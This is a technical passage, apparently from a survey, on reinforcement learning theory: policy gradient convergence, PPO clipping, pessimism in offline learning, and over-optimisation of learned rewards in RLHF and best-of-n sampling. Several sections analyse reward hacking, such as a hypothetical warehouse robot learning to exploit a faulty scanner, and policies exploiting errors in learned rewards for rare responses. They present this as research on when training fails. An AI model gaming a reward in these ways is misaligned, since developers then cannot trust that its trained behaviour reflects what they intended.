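GORP memorises a single sequence of actions, so it fails in random environments. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds randomness to the BRIDGE environments by giving the agent's previous action a 25% chance of repeating at each step. In more than half of these environments, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return.

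Their new algorithm, SQIRL, replaces GORP's averages with a neural network trained by regression, so it can estimate values for states it has never seen. It still explores only at random and looks at most five steps ahead. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. However, Laidlaw and colleagues had to search for settings that worked in each environment. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical competitor.

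*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that solve maths problems. Writing an answer is a deterministic process in which each new token (a word or part of a word) leads to a new state, and the only reward is 1 for a correct answer at the end. The paper proves that acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function is always optimal in this setting. A token's Q-value is the chance that a random continuation leads to a correct answer. This is above zero exactly when a correct answer is still possible, so the greedy policy picks a token that keeps a correct answer possible whenever there is one. The theorem does not cover the mountain race because the forest's expected reward is 3/4, not 0 or 1.

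But the theorem doesn't make the problem easy. If exactly one sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is correct, a random policy finds it about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. The practical algorithm, ROVER, starts from a pretrained model, which supplies most of the guidance that random sampling lacks. On three sets of competition problems, it solved 8.2 percentage points more than existing methods with one attempt per problem, and 16.8 points more with 256 attempts. These results are evidence that a simpler training method can work well for such models, but they don't test whether the effective horizon predicts how hard a problem is.

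The largest gap in this explanation is generalisation. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, an agent can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions, and the effective horizon doesn't account for what the agent could transfer from one state to a similar one. The theory for SQIRL assumes that the network predicts accurately on data like its training data. It doesn't explain why networks do this, and it gives no guarantee for states unlike those in training. Computing the effective horizon exactly also requires a full table of the environment, so nobody can do this in advance for a robot or a language model.

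### What a hardness theorem can support

Suppose the warehouse robot can exploit a faulty scanner only through one particular sequence of 20 moves, out of 4²⁰ (about a trillion) possible sequences. If the robot starts out acting at random and nothing short of the full sequence earns any extra reward, there is good reason to think it will never learn the exploit. If the scanner instead registers one extra parcel for each correct move, GORP finds the sequence in 1,600 steps. A robot that starts from a pretrained policy might not need to search for it at all.

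The hardness theorems don't support the argument, because they show only that every algorithm fails on some environment in a class, not that the warehouse is such an environment. Computational hardness results have the same limitation. Practical solvers routinely handle logic puzzles with many thousands of variables, although no known method is fast on all such puzzles. The theorems are also about finding near-optimal policies, and an agent that fails to find one can still find a mediocre policy that does harm.

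To claim that an agent won't learn a behaviour, the developer would need a lower bound for the actual environment, reward, training method and starting policy. A simple experiment can refute the claim, because a behaviour that random rollouts with a few steps of lookahead can find clearly isn't hard to learn. But failing to find the behaviour this way doesn't establish the claim, since a deep learning agent may still find it, as PPO did in at least 27 of the randomised environments that SQIRL failed to solve.

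The theorems are more useful for challenging a developer's promise that the agent will learn something, such as how to handle fragile parcels safely. Even with a perfect simulator, knowing that the optimal values are a linear function of the robot's features is not enough to guarantee that the agent will learn it.

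## Policy gradient: convergence in the limit and behaviour in finite time

PPO, one of the two deep learning agents that Laidlaw and colleagues trained, is a policy gradient method. It changes the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that most increases expected reward, rather than deriving the policy from estimates of Q⋆. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses such methods. In the simplest setting they provably reach an optimal policy, but the proof puts no limit on how long this takes. Until then, a policy gradient agent mostly reinforces what it already does.

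### The policy gradient theorem

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which value rises fastest:

∇V(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a)].

Here the states are those the policy visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions are those it takes. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Changing a policy also changes which states the agent reaches, yet the formula contains no derivative of the transition probabilities. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from experience, without a model of its environment. Following that estimate makes actions more likely when they turn out better than average.

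In a softmax policy, each action in each state has a number called a logit, θ(s, a), and

π(a | s) = e^θ(s, a) / Σ e^θ(s, a′), summed over all actions a′.

For this policy the theorem reduces to

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1−γ) · d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a),

where d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in s. An action's logit moves in proportion to its advantage multiplied by the probability that the policy already gives it.

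Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions. Its average reward at the start is 0.304, and a step size of 1 gives the following first update.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.696 | +0.007 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.296 | +0.145 |
| Worst | 0.50 | 0 | −0.304 | −0.152 |

The middling action's logit rises about 21 times as much as the best action's, although its advantage is less than half as large. The gradient is exact, so noise does not cause this. The best action's probability rises very slightly at first and then falls to about 0.2% after some 400 updates, when the agent takes the middling action more than 99% of the time. Learning then almost stops, because the middling action's value is now close to the policy's average and the agent hardly ever takes the best action. The best action reaches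 a probability of one half only after about 1,500 updates.

### Convergence to an optimal policy

The agent in the example does converge to the optimal value. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves convergence for finite MDPs with a separate logit for every state-action pair. If the agent follows the exact gradient with a step size of at most (1−γ)³/8, and training has a positive probability of starting in each state, then the policy's value converges to V⋆ in every state.

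This is surprising because the value is not a concave function of the policy, so gradient ascent could in principle stop at a bad policy. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it goes right at both of two steps, which it does with probabilities p and q. Its value is pq. At p = q = 1/2, halfway between never going right (value 0) and always going right (value 1), the value is 1/4, whereas a concave function would be at least 1/2 there. At p = q = 0 the gradient is zero, even though no policy is worse. A softmax policy never reaches a probability of exactly zero, but its gradient nearly vanishes whenever the policy is close to deterministic, whether it is good or bad.

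The proof first shows that no update lowers the value of any state, so the values must converge. If an action still had a positive advantage in the limit, its probability would have to go to zero, because the gradient does. But an action with a positive advantage has a rising logit, and Agarwal and colleagues show that the other logits cannot keep growing faster than it forever.

The condition on starting states takes the place of exploration. In the two-step example, an agent that sometimes starts at the second step learns to go right there even if p is nearly zero, and going right at the first step then becomes worthwhile. Without such starts, the factor d(s) shrinks the updates in states the agent seldom reaches. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether convergence can fail in that case, but they show how small the gradient can get. In a chain of H + 2 states with four actions each and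 a reward only at the far end, every policy that takes the right action less than a quarter of the time has a tiny gradient. For H = 600, the gradient's size is below 10⁻⁷¹ even though the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum, so an agent that stopped training because its gradient was that small would stop far from optimal.

### How long convergence can take

The theorem gives no rate. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that no reasonable rate exists for the plain method. For any γ above 0.96 and a large enough number of states S, they construct an MDP with at most three actions per state in which bringing the average shortfall down to 0.07 takes at least

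(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates, where η is the step size and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The effective horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent. The agent has every advantage that the convergence theorem asks for: exact gradients, a uniform starting distribution over states, and an initial policy that gives all actions equal probability.

The MDP contains a chain of key states, whose length is proportional to the effective horizon. An action that is best in the long run can look worse than its alternatives until the agent has learned to act well in the states it leads to. In the meantime its probability falls, and the further it falls, the longer it takes to recover. The number of updates each key state needs is at least roughly the number needed two places earlier in the chain, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes a million updates, the state two places later takes at least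 about a billion, and the state twenty places later at least about 10³⁴⁶, ignoring constants.

Like the hardness theorems for large environments, this result concerns a specially constructed environment. Li and colleagues don't give values for the constants, so the formula can't be used to predict anything about a particular task. But the result does show that the convergence theorem can't guarantee what happens within any realistic amount of training.

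### Natural gradients and entropy

The delay comes from multiplying each advantage by the action's probability. The natural policy gradient removes that factor by rescaling the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. With a softmax policy, the update becomes

θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + η/(1−γ) · A(s, a).

In the three-action example, the best action's logit now rises by 0.696 on the first update and the middling action's by 0.296. The best action's probability passes one half on the tenth update instead of around the 1,500th.

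Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method comes within ε of optimal after at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates, whatever the number of states or actions. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible value, the bound is 20,000 updates. However, they assume that the agent knows the advantage of every action, including those it never takes. If it draws 64 samples per update from the policy in the example, more than half of its batches won't contain the best action. When the agent has to approximate the advantages, the error bound again depends on how well the training states cover those that an optimal policy would visit.

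Another remedy is to keep probabilities from getting too small. Agarwal and colleagues add a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, which gives the plain gradient a polynomial bound. But for 100 states, five actions, a uniform start and the same γ and ε, that bound can be as high as 8 × 10²³ updates. Engineers more often add a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) reports that natural gradients with this bonus shrink the remaining error by a constant factor per update. However, the agent converges to a slightly different policy, whose value can be up to τ·log A/(1−γ) below the optimum. With τ = 0.1, the agent in the example would end up taking the best action 98.2% of the time and the middling one almost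 all the rest.

### Which reward errors matter

So far the reward has been correct. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask what happens when a policy gradient method trains on a proxy reward that differs from the true one on some outputs. They model a language model as a softmax policy that chooses a complete output y for a single prompt. Each output has a fixed vector of features φ(y), its logit is the product φ(y)·θ, and the parameters follow the exact gradient of expected proxy reward in continuous time. The logit of y then changes at the rate

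π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z) φ(z)·φ(y), summed over the other outputs z.

The first term is the usual product of probability and advantage. The second arises because updating one output also moves outputs with similar features up or down.

Since each output's influence is proportional to its probability, a reward error on a very improbable output should hardly matter. Shang and colleagues prove this for a limited training time T. Let Δ be the largest error and B the length of the longest feature vector. If the affected outputs have a combined initial probability of at most

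2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

then training on the proxy reward and training on the true reward produce policies within ε of each other at every moment up to T. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs.

The maximum probability allowed for the affected outputs falls steeply as the training time T grows. With B = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is about one in a million for T = 1 but only 4 × 10⁻²⁴ for T = 5. This is partly because the proof is loose, but training can also make wrongly rewarded outputs likely even when they start out rare. Suppose that in the three-action example the reward of 1 is a mistake and the other two actions earn nothing. The probability of the wrongly rewarded action then rises from 1% to 50% in about 72 units of training time.

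Their main theorem concerns mediocre outputs, whose reward is above the policy's current average but below the maximum. Let p be the initial probability of the best output. If a mediocre output is far more probable, reaching near-optimal reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) units of time. If the proxy reward wrongly gives that mediocre output the lowest reward, reaching near-optimal reward takes at most on the order of 1/p. The time saved by using the wrong reward therefore grows without limit as p approaches zero.

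The example shows the same effect, since lowering the middling action's reward from 0.6 to 0 brings the best action's probability to one half after about 72 updates instead of 1,500. This speedup is larger than the theorem guarantees, because the ratio of its two rates is only p^(−1/13), which reaches 10 when p is 10⁻¹³. The full version of the theorem also assumes that the policy starts with nearly 90% of its probability on the mediocre output, and that the outputs' feature vectors are perpendicular to one another.

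If the best and mediocre outputs have opposing features, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best output. Agarwal and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to policies with a separate logit for every action. If the two outputs have similar features, reinforcing the mediocre one can help, and when they are extremely similar it may even be necessary.

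From these results Shang and colleagues derive a classification of reward errors by their effect on training.

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets more reward than the best one | Harmful: training can converge on the bad output |
| A bad output that is likelier than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful: training can stall there |
| An output wrongly gets less than the policy's initial average reward | Benign, unless it is the best output |
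| An output that the initial policy almost never produces gets the wrong reward | Benign over a limited training time |
| A mediocre output that is likelier than the best one gets a low reward | Beneficial: training avoids stalling there |

Whether an error in the reward function is harmful can therefore depend on the initial policy, so counting the function's errors does not show how good it is for training.

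### Tests on language models

Shang and colleagues acknowledge three simplifications: the policy is a linear softmax, the gradients are exact, and there is only one prompt. They ran two sets of experiments to test whether the conclusions hold without them.

The first experiment concerned reward models, networks that learn to predict human preferences and supply the reward. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks the preferred output first. Shang and colleagues changed this score to ignore a mistake if every dispreferred output still gets a reward below the language model's average. They then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model in place of the true reward. The new score was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the largest gain, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.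 Giving less weight to mistakes on improbable outputs did not consistently help, so the experiment lends little practical support to that part of the theory.

In the second set, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally likely at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some lopsided cases, however, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Partial credit is also useful when the model almost never gets everything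 right, because the all-or-nothing reward then gives it nothing to learn from.

### Rare strategies, wanted and unwanted

The limit theorem implies that an agent trained indefinitely converges to maximising the reward as specified, including any faults in it. After a finite amount of training, however, the finite-time results show that the agent may have learned only the best of the things it was already likely to do.

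Suppose the three actions are the warehouse robot's options. Going to the corner with the faulty scanner gives a reward of 1, moving parcels gives 0.6 and standing idle gives 0. After 1,000 updates, the robot moves parcels, as its engineers want, more than 99% of the time and goes to the corner 0.3% of the time. If they train it for another 500 updates with the same reward and algorithm, it goes to the corner half the time. A long period of good behaviour during training is therefore weak evidence that the agent's behaviour has settled.

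A delay can become more permanent when the agent learns from samples, because the reward cannot directly reinforce a strategy the agent never tries, such as the scanner exploit that takes 20 exact moves. The agent could still reach a rare strategy through similar behaviour that does earn reward.

Anything that makes the strategy likelier at the start weakens this protection. If the robot begins with a 20% chance of going to the corner and 40% for each alternative, the corner's logit rises 1.75 times as much as the logit for moving parcels from the very first update. Pretraining, instructions in a prompt, or partial rewards for steps along the way could all have this effect. The delay also doesn't distinguish between good and bad strategies. If the action with reward 1 were a safer way to move parcels, the robot would be just as slow to learn it. (Whether an agent that ends up maximising reward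 thereby has reward as its goal is a separate dispute.)

### How closely PPO follows the theory

Engineers rarely use the plain gradient. Li and colleagues suggest that the fast convergence of natural gradients helps explain the practical success of PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). TRPO does take approximate natural gradient steps, and a theorem guarantees improvement if those steps are small enough. As Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, the value rises by at least

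estimated gain − 2ξγD²/(1−γ)²,

where ξ is the size of the largest advantage and D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, the estimated gain is at most 200D and the penalty is 19,800D². The theorem can therefore guarantee improvement only for updates that move at most about 1% of the probability in any state. In Qi and colleagues' version for language models, the corresponding limit for a response of 1,000 tokens is about 0.1%.

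PPO replaces the limit on D with clipping, a rule that takes less computation. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old. Once that ratio has risen by more than about 20% for an action with positive advantage, or fallen by more than about 20% for one with negative advantage, moving it further in the same direction no longer increases the objective.

In early tests on simulated walking robots, policy gradient algorithms departed widely from the theory. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the gradients that PPO and TRPO estimate from about 2,000 steps of experience with a reference estimate from ten million. The two correlated poorly, and sometimes not at all or negatively, even while the agents were improving. On one task, the value network's predictions were off by about 50%. Later in training, steps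 that raised the algorithm's objective often lowered the actual reward.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, then showed that clipping does not enforce its limit. All ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so clipping does not affect the first step, which can exceed the limit. In their runs, the largest ratios consistently exceeded it, although the average change in the policy stayed small. Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from code details, such as rescaling rewards and gradually reducing the learning rate. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they also found that PPO performed just as well without clipping. This undercuts the suggestion that PPO's success reflects the convergence theory.

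For language models, *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) replaces clipping with an explicit limit on how far each token's distribution can move, and reports faster, more stable training on mathematics and code. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a smooth penalty instead. *EPIC* (October 2026) points out that the exact weight for a token depends on the product of the ratios of all tokens up to that point. If 100 tokens in a row each have a ratio of 1.01, every ratio is well inside the clipping range, but their product is about 2.7. Each paper tests its own method, so the size of the improvements is less certain than the flaw the methods address.

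Qi and colleagues show that the flaw particularly affects rare behaviour. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which PPO clips, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% but gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within the clipping range. If clipping worked exactly as intended, a token that starts at 0.0001 would need about 47 rounds of fresh data to reach one half, even if it earned the highest reward every time. Limiting the distance between policies instead, as the theory recommends, would let rare behaviour, wanted or unwanted, grow faster.

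## Optimising a reward learned from data

Policy gradient methods need a reward for every output, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore often fit a reward to a fixed set of human judgements and then optimise it. The fitted reward is least reliable where data are scarce, and an agent that maximises it tends to choose outputs whose reward is overestimated. Offline reinforcement learning, which uses only a fixed dataset, has the same weakness in a simpler form.

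### Coverage and pessimism

How much an agent can learn from a dataset depends on the coverage coefficient introduced earlier. To write it as a formula, let d⋆(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends on a state-action pair, and d_b(s, a) the pair's share of the records. Then

C⋆ = max over (s, a) of d⋆(s, a) / d_b(s, a).

C⋆ is 1 if the records match the optimal policy's behaviour exactly. State-action pairs that the optimal policy never visits don't affect C⋆, however rare they are in the records.

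Chen and colleagues analyse an algorithm that finds an ε-optimal policy from a number of records of order

S·C⋆ / ((1−γ)³ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. The rate for a simulator has A in place of C⋆. With 1,000 states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a simulator has to supply about 10 million samples. A dataset with C⋆ = 2 needs only 2 million records, because it already concentrates on good actions, but one with C⋆ = 200 needs 200 million.

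The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the records and runs value iteration with a penalty:

Q(s, a) = max{r(s, a) + γ · (average of V over the recorded next states) − b(s, a), 0}.

The penalty b(s, a) shrinks as the number of records of the pair (s, a) grows, and it lowers the estimate to zero for a pair with no records.

The simplest case to follow has one state and noisy rewards. The penalties are large enough that, with high probability, every action's true reward lies within its penalty of its recorded average. The chosen action has the highest penalised average, so its true reward is at least the best action's penalised average. This is at least the best action's true reward minus twice its penalty. The loss is therefore at most twice the best action's penalty, which is small when the data cover that action well, even if they cover the others poorly.

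In the earlier example, two actions are worth 1 and 0, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the data contain 10,000 trials of the first action and one of the second. Choosing the higher average picks the worse action about 16% of the time. A pessimistic agent subtracts penalties of 0.03 and 3.2 from the averages, at 95% confidence, and picks the worse action in only about one dataset in 60,000. An optimistic agent would add these amounts instead and pick the worse action about 98% of the time. If it were learning online, its next trial would start to correct the mistake, but it can't run more trials when the dataset is fixed.

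Pessimism is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Chen and colleagues construct environments in which all but one of the states offer two actions with slightly different transition probabilities, and these states together make up only a small share of the records. An algorithm has to identify the better action in most of these states, which takes on the order of S·C⋆/((1−γ)³ε²) records.

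### From preferences to a policy

This analysis assumes that the agent knows the reward function and has to learn only the transitions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward also comes from data. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns a reward r̂ that predicts their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

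1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))),

where r is the true reward. An advantage of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time.

The developer then trains the policy to maximise the average of r̂ minus a KL penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses that the new policy π gives. The policy that maximises this objective is

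π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If π̂ maximises r̂ without a penalty, its regret against any comparison policy π⋆ under the true reward is at most

(average of |r̂ − r| under π⋆) + (average of |r̂ − r| under π̂),

because π̂ scores at least as well as π⋆ under r̂. Good coverage of π⋆ keeps the first average small. The second depends on the policy that comes out of training, and training favours responses whose predicted reward is too high. (Some errors are harmless or even speed up learning, as the policy gradient results show, but this bound counts every error at full size.)

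Suppose the reference policy gives one of two responses. The common one has a true reward of 0.9, which the reward model predicts correctly. The rare one has probability 0.001, a true reward of 0 and a predicted reward of 1. The reward model's mean error under the reference policy is only 0.001, and the reference policy covers the common response almost perfectly. But a policy that fully optimises the predicted reward always gives the rare response, so its regret is 0.9.

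A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough, but the mean error is not enough to determine which β is safe. With β = 0.1, the rare response's odds increase by a factor of e, which raises its probability to about 0.3% and leaves a regret of 0.002. The probability then rises abruptly, from 13% at β = 0.02 to 96% at β = 0.01, where the odds increase by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

### When a low average error is enough

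Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this failure an error-regret mismatch and work out when it can happen. They divide the reward error by the range of the true reward, and scale regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. For a permitted error ε and a regret limit L, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with mean error at most ε leads only to policies with regret below L.

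Their first theorem is reassuring. If the data distribution gives every state-action pair some probability, there is an ε small enough to make it safe. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition. With a single state, it reduces to

ε < D_min · L / √2,

where D_min is the probability of the rarest action in the data. In the worst case, the condition is tight up to the factor of √2. In the two-response example, it guarantees a regret below 0.1 on this scale if the scaled mean error is below 0.00007. That is stricter than this example needs, because the rare response can overtake the common one only when the scaled mean error reaches 0.001. A language model has responses with probabilities far below one in a billion, so the condition would require an error that no developer could reach or even measure.

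The second result fixes ε in advance. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and everything that policy does has a combined probability below ε in the data. A reward model can then give that policy's behaviour the highest reward, be exactly right everywhere else, and still have a mean error of at most ε.

Better data collection doesn't always help. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state. In any data distribution, their shares can't add up to more than 1, so at least one policy has a share of no more than ε, which makes the distribution unsafe. For ε = 1%, 100 such policies are enough. Fluri's example is a chatbot that can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Labellers will see few or no examples of some styles.

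Similar results hold for regularised training, which penalises departures from a reference policy. A small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, a data distribution is unsafe if it contains too little of some worst-case policy's behaviour. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this second result for RLHF with a KL penalty. It applies if, for every prompt, some bad response is sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy.

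The KL penalty can't stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward for rare responses, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. A response with probability one in a million appears in about two comparisons per million, so however wrong its learned reward is, it changes the average error in the predicted choices by at most 0.000002. Yet with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a learned reward 2 higher than that of every other response raises its probability to 99.8%.

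These are worst-case results, so a data distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits the data, whether or not a real training run would produce that model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They offer the theorems as a possible explanation for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and as weak evidence that current alignment methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. The paper also gives a set of linear inequalities that hold exactly when a distribution is safe for unregularised training, but computing them requires the true reward function, which nobody has.

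Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to measuring outcomes against the best and worst policies. In the two-response example, always giving the rare response has regret 1 on the scaled measure. Adding a third response worth −1,000 would reduce the regret of the same behaviour to below 0.001 without changing its consequences. They propose comparing the agent with what happens if nobody deploys it, and measuring the severity of any harm against an outcome unrelated to human preferences. By that standard, an agent with high regret could be anything from useful but improvable to catastrophic.

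### Heavy-tailed errors

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying close to the base model and gaining no true reward. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

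Suppose the proxy reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t above 1. A policy could follow the base model 99.9% of the time and otherwise give a response whose error exceeds a million. Such responses make up one in 10¹² of the base model's output. The KL divergence is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or 0.028, yet the average proxy reward rises by at least about 1,000. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the average true reward doesn't change. Choosing responses with larger errors less often can increase the proxy reward further while reducing the divergence, so no value of β prevents the proxy reward from rising without a gain in true reward.

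With light-tailed errors, however, weakening the penalty can keep increasing the true reward. For example, if the true reward and the error are independent and both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the optimal policy under the penalty raises the average of each by 1/β, so half the improvement in the proxy reward comes from the true reward.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. The theorem therefore matters mainly for other sources of reward, such as a program's measured profit. But light tails don't guarantee safety. The reward in the two-response example stays within a fixed range, so it can't be heavy-tailed, yet the example still fails at β = 0.01 because the reward's error falls entirely on a bad response.

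### Choosing the best of n responses

Developers can also optimise a learned reward without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the base model generates n responses and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Optimisation becomes stronger as n increases.

Suppose most responses have a true reward of 0.5. One in 100 has a true reward of 0.9, and the reward model scores both kinds correctly. One in 1,000 is flawed, with a true reward of 0 but a predicted reward of 1. If the response with the highest predicted reward is selected, the average true reward is 0.50 with one sample, 0.53 with ten and 0.70 with about 160, where it peaks. It then falls to 0.33 with 1,000 samples and below 0.05 with 3,000, because the samples are increasingly likely to include a flawed response. This rise and fall is called reward over-optimisation.

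Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general regret bound for the method. Let R be the largest possible reward and ε_r the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. Let C be the average, over the comparison policy's responses, of the ratio between their probability under that policy and under the base model. This is a milder requirement than a limit on the largest ratio. If 99% of the comparison policy's responses have a ratio of 2 and the other 1% have a ratio of 1,000, C is only about 12. Leaving out constants, and for n large enough compared with C, the regret is at most

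R·C·log(R/ε_r)/n + √n·ε_r.

The first term accounts for the chance that none of the n responses is good enough, and the second accounts for the reward model's errors. Best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely as under the base model, so the average error can grow from ε_r to at most √n·ε_r.

With R = 1, C = 10 and ε_r = 0.001, the bound is 0.70 for n = 100, 0.08 for n = 2,700 and 1 for n = 1,000,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret grows as ε_r√n, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no choice of n brings the regret below the order of ε_r^(2/3), which is 0.01 for this reward model.

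Any method that relies on such a reward model has a worst-case regret of at least ¼·√C·ε_r when C ≥ 16. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves regret of the same order. It draws n responses to find a cut-off λ, then goes through a second set, rejecting responses with predicted rewards below λ and accepting each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its predicted reward exceeds λ. This approximates the best policy under a χ² penalty, which grows with the square of the probability ratio, whereas the KL penalty grows with its logarithm.

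In the two-response example with β = 0.01, the rare response has a probability of 1.1% under the χ² penalty and 96% under the KL penalty. Under the χ² penalty, its probability is 0.2% at β = 0.1 and reaches 10% only at β = 0.001. At the theoretically recommended value, β = ε_r/√C, which is about 0.03 here, its probability is 0.4% and the regret is 0.004.

The χ² penalty also takes less computation. Simulating it by drawing and rejecting responses takes about R/β samples, while simulating the KL penalty can take e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 20 samples compared with up to about 485 million. Once the cut-off and the acceptance rule are in place, drawing more samples never raises the regret above the bound for that β, a guarantee that best-of-n lacks.

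Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can miss the optimal rate whatever β is. However, in *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) prove that it achieves this rate when the errors follow a normal distribution, so the result again depends on the shape of the errors. Their method adds random noise to the predicted rewards before picking the highest, which protects the privacy of the people who supplied the preferences. For large n, this has the same effect as a KL penalty. The method can need an impractical number of samples. For ε_r = 0.35, C = 2 and rewards of up to 5, the best noise level requires more than two billion responses per prompt.

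### Over-optimisation in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented over-optimisation in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised for a smaller model's score, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, the score given by the large model first rose and then fell.

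Huang and colleagues tested the effect on questions with known answers, so they could measure the true reward directly. The base model was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. Each cell of the table gives the percentage change in accuracy produced by best-of-n with 8,192 responses, then the change produced by InferenceTimePessimism with the same limit.

| Reward model | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths and chemistry (MMLU) | Competition maths (MATH) |
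|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than a single response on two of the three tests. With the other three reward models, it improved accuracy on all three tests, even at 8,192 responses. This improvement could not have been predicted from the bound, because at that n, √n·ε_r is below the largest possible reward of 1 only if ε_r is below 0.011, which is a very demanding standard for a reward model. The second term does eventually dominate, as the theory predicts, but the theory is little help in working out when this happens in practice.

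The case for the pessimistic method is weaker than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each setting but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n, which might have done better with fewer samples. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. They suspect that the tests were too easy for best-of-n. When every answer is either right or wrong, the ideal policy makes all correct answers more likely by the same factor. The average and largest ratios are then equal, and a separate theorem predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal if n is chosen well. Jain and colleagues used the same three benchmarks with two language models. They also found that best-of-n gets worse beyond a critical n, while their methods with added noise do not.

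### What the remedies cost

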